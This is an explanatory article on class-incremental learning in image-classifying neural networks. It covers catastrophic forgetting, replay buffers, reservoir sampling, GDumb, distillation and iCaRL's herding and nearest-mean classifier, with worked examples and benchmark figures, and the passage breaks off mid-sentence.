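# Class-incremental learning: how replay, iCaRL, weight aligning and DER retain old classes, and what a fixed memory costs them

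## The learning problem, its benchmarks and why networks forget

Class-incremental learning is a machine learning problem in which a program learns to recognise new categories, or classes, a few at a time. It might learn cups and plates first, then forks and spoons some weeks later, and must then tell all four apart. Most research concerns neural networks that classify photographs. The network has one round of training for each batch of new classes, called a step (or "task" in many papers). In each step, it trains on all the images of the new classes, but most or all of the images from earlier steps are no longer available.

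The usual definition of class-incremental learning comes from *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016), which sets three requirements. The learner must learn from a stream in which examples of different classes appear at different times. At any moment, it must provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far. Its memory and computation must stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly, as classes accumulate. Without the third requirement, one could solve the problem by keeping every image and retraining on everything whenever a new class appeared.

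van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, report that companies often retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, despite the large cost. Others don't have that option. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, mention robots with little storage, and health applications where the law forbids keeping patients' data for long.

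In *Class-Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the training data as a sequence $D^1, \dots, D^B$, with class sets $Y_1, \dots, Y_B$ that do not overlap. At step $b$ the network trains on $D^b$, sometimes with a small store of old examples. It is then tested on every class in $Y_1 \cup \dots \cup Y_b$, without being told which step each test image belongs to.

In task-incremental learning, an easier version of the problem, each test image comes with a label for the step it belongs to. The program then only has to tell a fork from a spoon, or a cup from a plate, and never a cup from a fork. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) points out that one can avoid forgetting here by training a separate network for each step and using the step label to pick the right one. That solution isn't available in class-incremental learning,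 because the program must also work out, at least implicitly, which step the image belongs to. Many methods that do well in the easier version are nearly worthless in the harder one, so it helps to check which version a reported accuracy refers to.

### From image to class score

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an image $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$. The classifier head, the last layer, holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. The dot product of $w_k$ and $\phi(x)$ is the class's score, or logit, $o_k = w_k^\top \phi(x)$. When new classes arrive, the head gains new weight vectors and the feature extractor's architecture stays the same.

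The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the correct class $y$ received:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y .$$

Training is gradient descent on this loss. For a small batch of images, the algorithm computes how $L$ would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

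### Why new classes erase old ones

If all the training images come from the new classes, the loss doesn't depend on how well the network classifies the old ones. Training starts from the old weights, and gradient descent changes them to reduce the loss on the new classes. The resulting network usually performs poorly on the old classes.

Part of the damage occurs in the classification head, where the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. An old class is never the correct one during the new step, so every update pushes its logit down. Masana and colleagues tested a simple fix, computing the softmax over only the current step's classes and leaving the old weight vectors unchanged. On a hundred-class dataset learned in ten steps, final accuracy rose from 7.9% to 10.1%. This gain is small, so most of the damage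 must have other causes.

Researchers name several causes of forgetting. As the weights of the feature extractor drift, the features of old images drift too, and the old weight vectors in the head no longer match them. If cups and forks are learned in different steps, the network never trains on them together, so nothing pushes it to develop features that separate them. Finally, logits learned in different steps need not be on the same scale. The newest classes usually score too high, and several later methods try to correct this recency bias.

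In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) split CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, into five steps of two classes each. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, for 50 passes over the data of each step. With no measure against forgetting, final accuracy over all ten classes was 19.62%, averaged over ten runs. The same network reached 92.20% when trained on all ten classes together. The last two classes make up a fifth of the test set, so a network that got 98% of those images right and every other image wrong would score about 19.6%. Rebuffi and colleagues observed this pattern directly on their own benchmark, where a network trained in steps without countermeasures predicted only classes from the last batch.

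In the same experiment, the network could barely tell the old classes apart even when the newest classes were excluded from the comparison. Buzzega and colleagues supplied the step of each test image, so that only the two logits of the right pair competed. Plain training then scored 61.02%, against 98.31% for joint training and 50% for guessing. If the newest pair stands at about 98%, the four older pairs must average roughly 52%, barely above chance. The features may still have held some information about the old classes, but the network as a whole could no longer use it.

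The network forgets because of the order in which the data arrives, not because it lacks capacity. The same architecture learns all ten classes without trouble when their images are mixed together.

Researchers call this sharp loss catastrophic forgetting, and they knew of it long before modern image networks. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that they do not. They taught a small network 17 sums with a one in them, such as 4 + 1, and then 17 sums with a two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network no longer answered the first set correctly. Changing the number of hidden units or the learning rate, or freezing some of the weights, did not help enough. People also forget when they learn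 similar material in succession, but far less, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting "catastrophic". In 1990 Ratcliff found the same effect in network models of recognition memory, and extra units did not cure it there either.

In 1995 Robins described a remedy called rehearsal, which means retraining the network on some of the old items along with the new. For cases where the old items are no longer available, he proposed "pseudorehearsal", which involves feeding the network random patterns, recording its outputs before the new training starts, and then training it to reproduce them. Rebuffi and colleagues credit this early literature with finding both of the main strategies against forgetting: rehearsal, and freezing part of the network while adding new parts.

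### Distillation and weight penalties: remedies without stored images

Pseudorehearsal is closely related to a more modern technique, knowledge distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one. The small model learns from the probabilities the large one assigns to every class, which hold more information than the label alone. For a photograph of a mug, the large model may give "bowl" a small probability and "bicycle" almost none.

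The trouble is that a well-trained network puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the informative remainder is tiny. Distillation therefore divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$\pi_k(x) = \frac{e^{o_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{o_j(x)/T}} .$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature flattens the distribution. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 turns the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The ranking stays the same, but the two small values are now large enough to affect training. A higher temperature also shrinks the gradients of the distillation loss, roughly by a factor of $T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply that loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with the loss on the true labels.

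Li and Hoiem turned distillation into a defence against forgetting in 2016, under the name Learning without Forgetting. Here the teacher is the network's own earlier self. Before a step begins, one saves a frozen copy of the network. Each new image then passes through both the copy and the network in training, and the loss becomes

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \; - \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{old}} \pi_k^{\text{copy}}(x)\, \log \pi_k(x) ,$$

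where both sets of $\pi$ run over the old classes only. The first term teaches the new classes. The second grows when the network's probabilities for the old classes depart from the copy's.

The method needs no old images. Given a photograph of a fork, the copy might return 0.7 for "cup" and 0.3 for "plate". Both labels are wrong, but a network that still produces those numbers for forks probably handles cups much as it did before. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues describe the new images as "anchor points" at which the old behaviour has to hold. This tends to work when the images of different steps have a similar structure, for instance when all are natural photographs. In general, there is no guarantee that images of forks are good anchor points for preserving how the network handles cups.

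Li and Hoiem designed the method for the easier problem, where it does very well. When Masana and colleagues trained networks on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 in ten steps, distillation reached a final accuracy of 76.6% with the step known, against 38.3% for plain training. With the step unknown, as in class-incremental learning, distillation roughly tripled the accuracy of plain training, from 10.1% to 30.2%, but this is still poor.

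Learning without Forgetting did not help on CIFAR-10 split into five steps of two classes. Buzzega and colleagues report 19.61% accuracy, within 0.01 points of plain training. The small size of the steps may be part of the reason. Rebuffi and colleagues ran a multi-class version of the method on CIFAR-100 and averaged the accuracies measured after each step. They got 64.5% with 50 classes per step, 44.4% with ten and 11.7% with two. Smaller steps also mean more of them, so these results alone can't separate the two effects. But the method also fails on CIFAR-10 with only five steps, which suggests that having only two classes per step is a problem in itself.

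A different approach is to protect the weights directly. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates how much each weight $\theta_i$ matters for the old classes and adds a penalty for moving the important ones:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \Omega_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2 .$$

The importance $\Omega_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in that weight affects the network's output probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

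This method performs poorly in class-incremental learning. van de Ven and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, introduced in five steps of two digits each. When the step each digit belonged to was known, it scored 99.06%, close to the 99.67% of joint training. When the step was not known, it scored 20.64%, barely above the 19.89% of plain training. Zhou and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 in ten steps. Its accuracy after the last step was 12.44%, compared with 9.09% for plain training and 23.25% for Learning without Forgetting.

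Their 2022 paper offers a hypothesis about why. Suppose the network learns to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3, while the penalty perfectly preserves the first skill. The network has still never had to tell 1 from 2. Preserving old skills is not enough, because the test requires comparisons that no training step contained. The argument also applies to Learning without Forgetting, and it fits the results above, where both methods do respectably when the step is known and poorly when it isn't. Van de Ven and colleagues think a method may have to bring the classes together, either during training, by replaying old data, or at test time, by comparing each image with a stored template of every class. Both approaches usually rely on a small memory of old training images, called exemplars.

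### Benchmarks, scores and memory rules

Most published comparisons use two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, which are larger, and many papers use a subset of 100 classes to save computation. Rebuffi and colleagues set the usual procedure, which is to put the classes in a fixed random order, train on one batch of classes at a time, and test after each batch on all the classes so far. On CIFAR-100 they used batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes and repeated each experiment with ten different class orders. On full ImageNet they used batches of 100.

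Benchmarks commonly divide the classes in one of two ways. One starts from zero and uses equal steps, for instance ten steps of ten classes. The other starts with a large base, typically 50 of the 100 classes, and spreads the rest over small steps, for instance ten steps of five. Masana and colleagues found that accuracy was generally higher with the 50-class base, probably because half the dataset already yields varied features that later classes can use. Even a network that freezes its features after the first step does much better with this base than when it starts from zero. Scores from the two splits are therefore not comparable.

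The two standard summary figures are last-step accuracy, which is the accuracy over all classes after the final step, and average incremental accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies after every step, each over the classes seen by then. For a method that forgets, the average is always higher because it includes the early steps, when there was little to forget. An average in the twenties can even come from a network that has forgotten every earlier class. For example, a network that gets 90% of the newest ten classes right and nothing else would score 90%, 45%, 30% and so on down to 9% over ten steps, for an average of 26.4%. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 26.25% and a last-step accuracy of 9.09% for plain training on CIFAR-100.

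Papers also define accuracy differently. Masana and colleagues use "average accuracy" to mean the average over the groups of classes, all tested after the same step. When every step adds the same number of classes, this equals the overall accuracy after that step. On ImageNet, Rebuffi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores, while other comparisons accept only the top one.

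A benchmark for methods that keep exemplars must also set how many they can store. Under a fixed total memory, the store holds at most $K$ exemplars. After $t$ classes, each class has $K/t$ exemplars, and every new class forces the method to delete some old ones. The usual limits, which follow Rebuffi and colleagues, are 2,000 exemplars for CIFAR-100 and 20,000 for ImageNet. Under a fixed per-class memory, every class permanently keeps the same number of exemplars, commonly 20, so the store grows with the number of classes. Masana and colleagues chose 20 because extra exemplars beyond that point improved accuracy less for the memory they used.

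On CIFAR-100, a fixed total of 2,000 exemplars and a fixed 20 per class give the same memory size once all 100 classes have been learned. After the first ten classes, though, the fixed total holds 200 exemplars of each class, ten times as many as the per-class rule allows. Two papers can therefore report the same final memory even though one method had far more old data in the early steps, which count as much as later steps in average incremental accuracy.

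Past 100 classes the comparison would reverse, because each class's share of the fixed total would fall below 20 exemplars and keep shrinking. The per-class rule avoids that, but its memory grows in proportion to the number of classes, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that memory be bounded or grow very slowly. Zhou and colleagues consider such growth unworkable in real systems and use the fixed total. But Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a memory that never grows can serve only a finite number of classes, because their method needs at least one exemplar of each.

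## Plain replay: storing old examples and training on them again

Replay is the simplest way to use a memory of old images. The learner keeps a few images from each step and mixes them into the training data of every later step. This is Robins's rehearsal with a limit on the number of stored items, and many papers call it experience replay. Most of the stronger methods for class-incremental learning include some form of replay, so they share its weaknesses.

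### One update at a time

For every update of the weights, the learner does the following:

1. It draws a small batch of images from the current step's data.
2. It draws a second batch at random from the memory.
3. It computes the cross-entropy loss on each batch and adds the two.
4. It moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sum.
5. It decides whether to store any of the new images, and which exemplars to delete to make room.

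Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, use ten new images and ten exemplars per update. During the first step there is nothing to replay, so they train on the ten new images alone. Some researchers weight the two losses. *TypiCore* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, gives the general form

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{memory}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{new}} ,$$

where $\lambda = 1/2$ amounts to the plain sum. It also updates the memory only at the end of each step, not after every batch.

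Plain replay acts on several causes of forgetting at once. Some training images now have old classes as their correct labels, training corrects any feature drift that raises the loss on the exemplars, and old and new classes, such as cups and forks, appear in the same batch. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) treats this last effect as a benefit separate from reduced forgetting, because seeing old and new data together also improves the features.

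Plain replay repeats the stored examples many times. If each update uses ten new images and ten exemplars from memory, one pass over 10,000 new images takes 1,000 updates. With 100 exemplars in memory, the network trains on each new image once and each exemplar about 100 times.

### Reservoir sampling

The learner still needs a rule for what to store. A natural choice is to keep a random sample of all the images seen so far. The length $S$ of the stream is not known in advance, so the learner can't simply pick $M$ random positions at the start and store the images that arrive there.

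Reservoir sampling solves this problem. Vitter, in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985), credits the basic version to Alan Waterman. The first $M$ images fill the memory. After that, when image number $t$ arrives, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to $t$. If the number is at most $M$, the new image overwrites the exemplar in that slot. Otherwise the algorithm discards the image. Image $t$ therefore enters with probability $M/t$. With 200 slots, the 201st image almost certainly gets in, while the 10,000th has a 2% chance.

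One might expect this to favour early images, since they enter more easily. They also face more chances of deletion, and the two effects cancel exactly. To see why, suppose that after $t$ images each of them is in memory with probability $M/t$. This holds at $t = M$, when the memory contains everything. When image $t+1$ arrives, it enters with probability $M/(t+1)$. An older exemplar loses its place only if the new image enters and also lands on its slot, which happens with probability

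$$\frac{M}{t+1} \cdot \frac{1}{M} = \frac{1}{t+1} .$$

The probability that an older image is still in memory is then

$$\frac{M}{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{t+1}\right) = \frac{M}{t}\cdot\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{M}{t+1} .$$

So if the claim holds after $t$ images, it holds after $t+1$. Whenever the stream stops, each of the $S$ images seen has the same probability $M/S$ of being in memory, and the algorithm only has to keep a running count of images to achieve this.

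Reservoir sampling also rarely writes to the memory. By Vitter's formula, if $S$ images pass a memory with $M$ slots, the expected number that ever enter is about $M(1 + \ln(S/M))$. For 200 slots and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, that's about 1,300.

A fair sample of images can still be a poor sample of classes. Take those 200 slots and 100 equally frequent classes. Each class can expect two exemplars, but the actual numbers vary. Any given slot has a 99% chance of holding something other than a cup, so the chance that no slot holds a cup is about

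$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.134 .$$

On average, about 13 of the 100 classes have no exemplar. (Treating the slots as independent gives 13.4, and the exact calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 13.3.) About 27 more have just one, and roughly a third have three or more. In later steps, the classes with no exemplar are no better protected than they would be without a memory.

The problem disappears in larger memories. With 2,000 slots, the chance that a particular class is missing is about two in a billion.

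### Keeping the classes balanced

Class-balanced storage removes this element of luck. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) gives each class a quota equal to the number of memory slots divided by the number of classes seen so far. The learner stores a new image if its class is new or below the quota. If the memory is full, it first deletes a random exemplar from the class with the most exemplars.

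A memory with 200 slots holds only cups at first. When plates arrive, they replace cups until each class has 100 exemplars. Adding forks reduces each class to about 67. After the hundredth class, each class has two.

This class-balancing rule needs a label for every image, which reservoir sampling doesn't. It also ignores how common each class is, which may or may not be desirable depending on the test. If one image in a thousand shows a fork, a reservoir with 200 slots holds 0.2 forks on average, which matches the stream's proportions but is nearly useless for recognising forks. Standard benchmarks weight all classes equally, so a balanced memory suits them.

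Once a class has reached its quota, the rule excludes all further images of it, so the exemplars are the first images of that class to arrive. This does no harm if the images arrive in random order. But if a robot sees cups in the kitchen first and in the office later, all its stored cup images would come from the kitchen.

### GDumb: training on the memory alone

Prabhu and colleagues designed GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", as a provocation. The sampler is the balanced rule above. The learner doesn't train on the stream. Instead, whenever predictions are needed, it trains a new network from scratch on only the stored exemplars. The network can't forget in the usual sense, because it learns all the classes together every time, but it has little data to learn from.

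GDumb used the same training settings in every experiment. Its scores on three benchmarks are below. The BiC method corrects recency bias in the last layer.

| Benchmark | GDumb | Plain replay | iCaRL | BiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five steps, one pass over the data, 1,000 exemplars (final accuracy) | 61.3% | 41.3% | 32.4% | – |
| CIFAR-100, 20 steps of five classes, many passes, 2,000 exemplars (average incremental accuracy) | 45.2% | – | 58.8% | 63.8% |
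| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and then one at a time, 20 exemplars per class (average incremental accuracy) | 58.4% | – | 44.2% | 47.1% |

The first row, which attracted the most attention, covers the setting where each learner could use a new image only once unless it had stored it. Plain replay trained on the whole stream as well as on its exemplars, yet it finished 20 points behind a network trained only on the exemplars. Learning the classes in sequence hurt plain replay more than the extra images helped it.

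When learners can train on each step's data many times, the result reverses. In the second row, GDumb trails iCaRL by almost 14 points on average, and after the last step GDumb reaches 24.1% against iCaRL's 42.9%. The images that GDumb discards are clearly valuable in this setting.

I would not lean on the third row, as GDumb's win there is hard to square with the second.

GDumb ends both CIFAR-100 benchmarks with 2,000 exemplars, and training from scratch on them gave 24.1% in the earlier one. Its average of 58.4% over 50 to 100 classes in the other looks too high for 20 images per class. That benchmark begins with a network that has already learned 50 classes, and GDumb may have benefited from it. Prabhu and colleagues suggest instead that bias-correcting methods deteriorate over many small steps, which plausibly explains the rivals' low scores but not GDumb's high one.

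GDumb is best treated as a minimum standard. It trains only on the memory, so a method that also trains on the stream should beat it. If it doesn't, its added complexity isn't helping. In 2020, many single-pass methods did not beat GDumb, while the better methods that make repeated passes did so on the 20-step benchmark.

GDumb is less convincing as a way to learn continually. Verwimp and colleagues object that nothing learned in one step helps with the next, which reduces the problem to choosing what to store. GDumb also depends completely on having a decent memory. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) proposes another deliberately simple baseline, which replaces learned features with random features of the raw pixels. It is aimed at small memories, and each baseline does well on benchmarks where the other struggles.

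### Plain replay against more elaborate methods

Masana and colleagues ran a similar check with ordinary replay, which they call fine-tuning with exemplars. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, replay with 2,000 exemplars reached a final accuracy of 37.9%, against 7.9% for plain training. Adding distillation or a weight penalty to replay made it worse. With the same memory, Learning without Forgetting, which uses distillation, reached 30.8%, and elastic weight consolidation, which uses a weight penalty, reached 28.1%. Both methods were designed to work without stored examples. A likely reason for the drop is that they keep the network close to its earlier state, which makes the new classes harder to learn, when the exemplars already help it retain the old ones.

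Plain replay was also competitive on harder data. On a dataset of 1,000 people's faces, learned in 25 steps with 5,000 exemplars, it scored 4.2 points below the best method, which reached 73.0%. It beat iCaRL, but this time elastic weight consolidation with exemplars did better than replay alone. In another test, with steps drawn from six very different datasets, including flowers, cars and aircraft, and five exemplars per class, no method clearly beat plain replay.

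Plain replay's main weakness is recency bias, which arises because new classes have far more training images than old ones. In the last of ten CIFAR-100 steps, a memory of 2,000 exemplars holds about 22 images for each of the 90 old classes, while each new class has 500. Methods that correct this bias usually score higher. With CIFAR-100 in five steps, plain replay scored 40.9%, iCaRL 43.5% and the best method 47.6%. These gains are much smaller than the gain from having a memory at all, so comparing a new replay method only with memory-free ones shows little about how much its new component helps.

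Random selection is also hard to beat. With plain replay, random exemplars gave 37.1% accuracy after ten steps, and herding, iCaRL's selection rule, gave 36.5%. Choosing the images about which the network was least certain lowered accuracy to 21.8%. Those images lie near the boundaries between classes, so a handful of them represents the typical class member poorly. Selection may matter more when memory is very small. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* (2026) starts from that premise and picks exemplars that cover the dense and varied regions of several feature spaces.

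### Overfitting to the stored images

A network trained repeatedly on the same hundred images can memorise them, which worried researchers early on. In 2019, Chaudhry and colleagues found that replaying even one exemplar per class helped, although the network had memorised it. They suggested that the new data acts as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting the exemplars in a way that fails on other images.

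Verwimp and colleagues examined why replay works despite the memorisation, and what harm the memorisation does. They studied how the loss changes with the network's weights. After the first step, the weights lie in a region where the loss on the first classes is low. Training on the second step without replay moves them out of that region. With replay, they stay inside it or at its edge, even after five steps. Networks trained with different random exemplars also ended up in the same region.

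Plain replay runs into trouble because it leaves the weights near the edge of the low-loss region. When a new step begins, the network already classifies the exemplars almost perfectly, so their gradients are tiny, while the new images have a high loss and large gradients. The first updates therefore mainly reduce the loss on the new classes. The loss on the exemplars then rises until the two sets of gradients balance, and the weights settle there.

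But the learner can estimate the boundary only from the exemplars. The loss on the exemplars closely matches the loss on the full data of the old classes near the starting point, but not near the boundary. On a subset of ImageNet, the loss on the exemplars was zero at the end of training, while the loss on the full data had risen considerably.

Based on this account, Verwimp and colleagues ran 10 or 20 extra updates on the memory alone after each step, to move the weights back from the edge. With 100 exemplars, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on handwritten digits and from 25.7% to 29.8% on the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 46.7% to 47.4%, which is within the variation between runs. With 1,000 exemplars, the gain on digits shrank to 1.6 points, as one would expect if small memories overfit most. The extra updates may also reduce recency bias, since they include no new images,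 so the gains don't prove that the landscape explanation is right.

*Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes theoretically between two problems with replaying a small memory. The stored examples represent the old data imperfectly, and training on them repeatedly makes the network rely on details specific to them. A larger memory reduces both problems.

### When replay increases forgetting

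Overfitting limits how much replay helps, and replaying an old example can even cause more forgetting than replaying nothing. *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even in linear regression with noiseless data and a single solution that fits every step.

Their worst case rests on three training samples. The first step contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second contains $x_3$. The samples $x_1$ and $x_3$ are orthogonal, but $x_2$ overlaps with both. For example, let

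$$x_1 = (1,0,0), \quad x_2 = (1,1,1), \quad x_3 = (0,1,0) .$$

Let $e$ be the difference between the model's weights and the correct ones, so the error on a sample $x$ is the dot product $e \cdot x$. Suppose $e = (0,1,-1)$ after the first step, so the errors on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are zero. In the second step, gradient descent makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the training samples.

Without replay, the learner only has to fit $x_3$, and $e$ becomes $(0,0,-1)$. The squared error is 1 on $x_2$ and still 0 on $x_1$. If the learner replays $x_2$, it must fit $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, and $e$ becomes $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$. This removes the error on $x_2$ but raises the squared error on the other old sample, $x_1$, from 0 to 0.25.

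Replay helps in this case, but it does harm if $x_1$ occurred in ten earlier steps and $x_2$ in only one. The total squared error over the old steps is then 1 without replay and 2.5 with it. As the number of steps grows, the average forgetting without replay shrinks towards zero, while with replay it stays roughly constant. Replay does worse here because it repeats the one unusual sample and leaves out the common one.

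Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove that replay can increase forgetting without an unlucky choice of exemplar. For some pairs of steps, replaying randomly chosen samples increases forgetting on average. They show that replay can't increase forgetting if there would be none without it. In their random setting, it also doesn't increase forgetting on average if the angle between the spaces spanned by the two steps' samples is large enough.

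Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits show the effect in a small but real class-incremental problem. When a network learned 0 and 1 and then 6 and 7, replay always helped. When it learned 0 and 6 first and then 1 and 7, replaying two samples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. They suspect that 0 and 6 look so similar that the boundary between them depends heavily on which few samples the network replays.

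This is little reason to avoid replay with memories of ordinary size. *Neural Succession* (2026) reports tests on 20 transitions from one task to another, with memories from 0 to 1,000 exemplars in increments of 25. Forgetting fell as the memory grew in all 20 transitions, and 325 exemplars or fewer were always enough to meet the paper's 10% criterion. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because increments of 25 would miss a rise in forgetting that ends at four samples. The first 25 exemplars reduced forgetting most where it was worst without replay, partly because there was more of it to reduce.

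*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) shows theoretically that a simple network can forget an early task even when it replays all its old data. This can happen if the noise the network memorises from later tasks outweighs the useful signal from the early one. Learning the tasks with the strongest signal first can prevent it. The analysis assumes two-class tasks, so it doesn't show how often such forgetting happens with photographs.

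Replay can also slow the learning of new classes. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, trained networks on 20 successive tasks from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their measure of error on the newest task rose from 1.01 without replay to 1.12 with a 10% buffer and 1.27 with a 50% buffer. Updates that must also fit the old classes fit the new ones less well, especially when the two have little in common. Deng et al. (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, find that when tasks are dissimilar, replaying the old data after training on the new task works better than mixing the two. Their hybrid method mixes in data from similar tasks and replays data from dissimilar ones afterwards, and it outperformed standard replay in their experiments with deep networks.

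## iCaRL: chosen exemplars, class means and distillation

iCaRL, short for "incremental classifier and representation learning", adds three things to plain replay. It chooses its exemplars by a rule, it adds a distillation loss to training, and it classifies images by comparing them with the average features of each class, without using the network's head. Rebuffi and colleagues presented it at a computer vision conference in 2017. Most later class-incremental methods adopted its use of exemplars, according to Masana and colleagues, and many papers still use it as a baseline.

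### One step in order

Suppose a network has learned cups and plates, and images of forks and spoons now arrive. With room for $K$ exemplars in total, iCaRL does the following:

1. It runs the current network on every training image, including the exemplars, and records the outputs for the old classes.
2. It adds weight vectors for the new classes to the head and trains the whole network on the new images and the exemplars together.
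3. It divides the memory equally. If the network has now seen $t$ classes, each may keep $m = K/t$ exemplars, up to rounding. iCaRL cuts every old class to that number.
4. It chooses $m$ exemplars for each new class, using a rule called herding, and discards the other new images.
5. To classify an image, it averages the features of each class's exemplars and picks the class with the nearest average.

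iCaRL trains on the new classes before it reduces the number of exemplars stored for each old class. With $K = 2{,}000$ exemplars in total and ten classes per step, the second step trains on 200 exemplars of each of the first ten classes, and each class's share falls to 100 only afterwards. The memory holds images rather than features because stored features would go out of date whenever the feature extractor changed.

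The head in iCaRL applies a sigmoid function to each logit in place of the softmax:

$$g_y(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-o_y(x)}} .$$

This gives every class its own number between 0 and 1, and the numbers need not add up to one. Each output has a target $z_{iy}$, where $i$ numbers the training images and $y$ the classes. For a new class, the target is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't. For an old class, it is the output that iCaRL recorded in the first stage. The function

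$$c(z, g) = -z \log g - (1-z)\log(1-g)$$

is smallest when the output $g$ equals its target $z$. The loss adds it up over all images and classes:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ \sum_{y\,\in\,\text{new}} c\big(z_{iy},\, g_y(x_i)\big) + \sum_{y\,\in\,\text{old}} c\big(z_{iy},\, g_y(x_i)\big) \Big] .$$

The sum over new classes is the classification loss, and the sum over old classes is the distillation loss.

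If the earlier network gave a photograph of a fork 0.2 for "cup" and 0.1 for "plate", the targets are 1 for "fork", 0 for "spoon", 0.2 for "cup" and 0.1 for "plate".

The same rule applies to exemplars. For a stored image of a cup, the label only sets the targets for "fork" and "spoon" to 0, while the targets for "cup" and "plate" come from the earlier network. If that network misclassified the image as a plate, the loss trains the new network to repeat the error.

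When the step begins, the outputs for old classes match their targets, so new images don't push the old logits down as they do in plain training. The distillation loss pulls the outputs back only once they drift.

### Herding by hand

When iCaRL removes exemplars of an old class to make room, most of that class's images have already been discarded, so it can't work out afresh which exemplars represent the class best. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore store the exemplars as an ordered list and always delete from the end. Because the list may be cut at any point, the average of its first $k$ exemplars should be close to the class mean for every $k$.

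Herding, which Welling described in 2009 as a way to pick representative samples, builds such a list greedily. Let $\mu$ be the mean feature vector of all the class's training images. The $k$-th exemplar is the image that brings the average of the list closest to $\mu$:

$$p_k = \arg\min_{x} \left\| \mu - \frac{1}{k}\Big( \phi(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \phi(p_j) \Big) \right\| ,$$

where $x$ runs over the images not yet chosen.

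In a simplified example, a class has five images with features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, so their mean is 4. Real features are long vectors, which iCaRL scales to length one.

| Choice | Average of the list if herding adds each remaining image | Image chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 1; 2 → 2; 3 → 3; 4 → 4; 10 → 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 → 2.5; 2 → 3; 3 → 3.5; 10 → 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 → 2.67; 2 → 3; 10 → 5.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 → 2.5; 10 → 4.75 | 10 |
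| 5 | 1 → 4 | 1 |

The order is 4, 3, 2, 10, 1. The published pseudocode doesn't include a condition to skip images already chosen, but without one the rule would select 4 every time.

If iCaRL later cuts this class to three exemplars, it keeps 4, 3 and 2. Their mean is 3, one unit below the true mean, which is slightly better than the average error of 1.2 for three images drawn at random. Herding preserves the spread of the class less well than its mean. The standard deviation falls from 3.16 for the five features to 0.82 for the three exemplars, and the outlier at 10 is gone.

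Exemplars 1, 2 and 10, with a mean of 4.33, would have come closer to the class mean than herding's three. But cutting that set to one exemplar would leave 2 at best, whereas herding's list would still leave 4. Herding can therefore match the mean less closely at a given size, because its list has to stay usable each time it is shortened.

Some papers use the word "herding" for a simpler rule. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) describes ranking the images by their distance from the class mean and keeping the nearest. In the example, this gives the order 4, 3, 2, 1, 10. The first three images are the same as in greedy herding, but the fourth is now 1, which lowers the average to 2.5. Greedy herding picks 10 fourth because the average of the first three is below the class mean, and adding 10 brings it closer.

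### Why class means keep up with the features

To classify an image $x$, iCaRL computes the average feature vector $\mu_y$ of the exemplars of each class, scales it to length one, and picks the class for which $\|\phi(x) - \mu_y\|$ is smallest. This is called nearest-mean-of-exemplars classification. Since all the vectors have length one,

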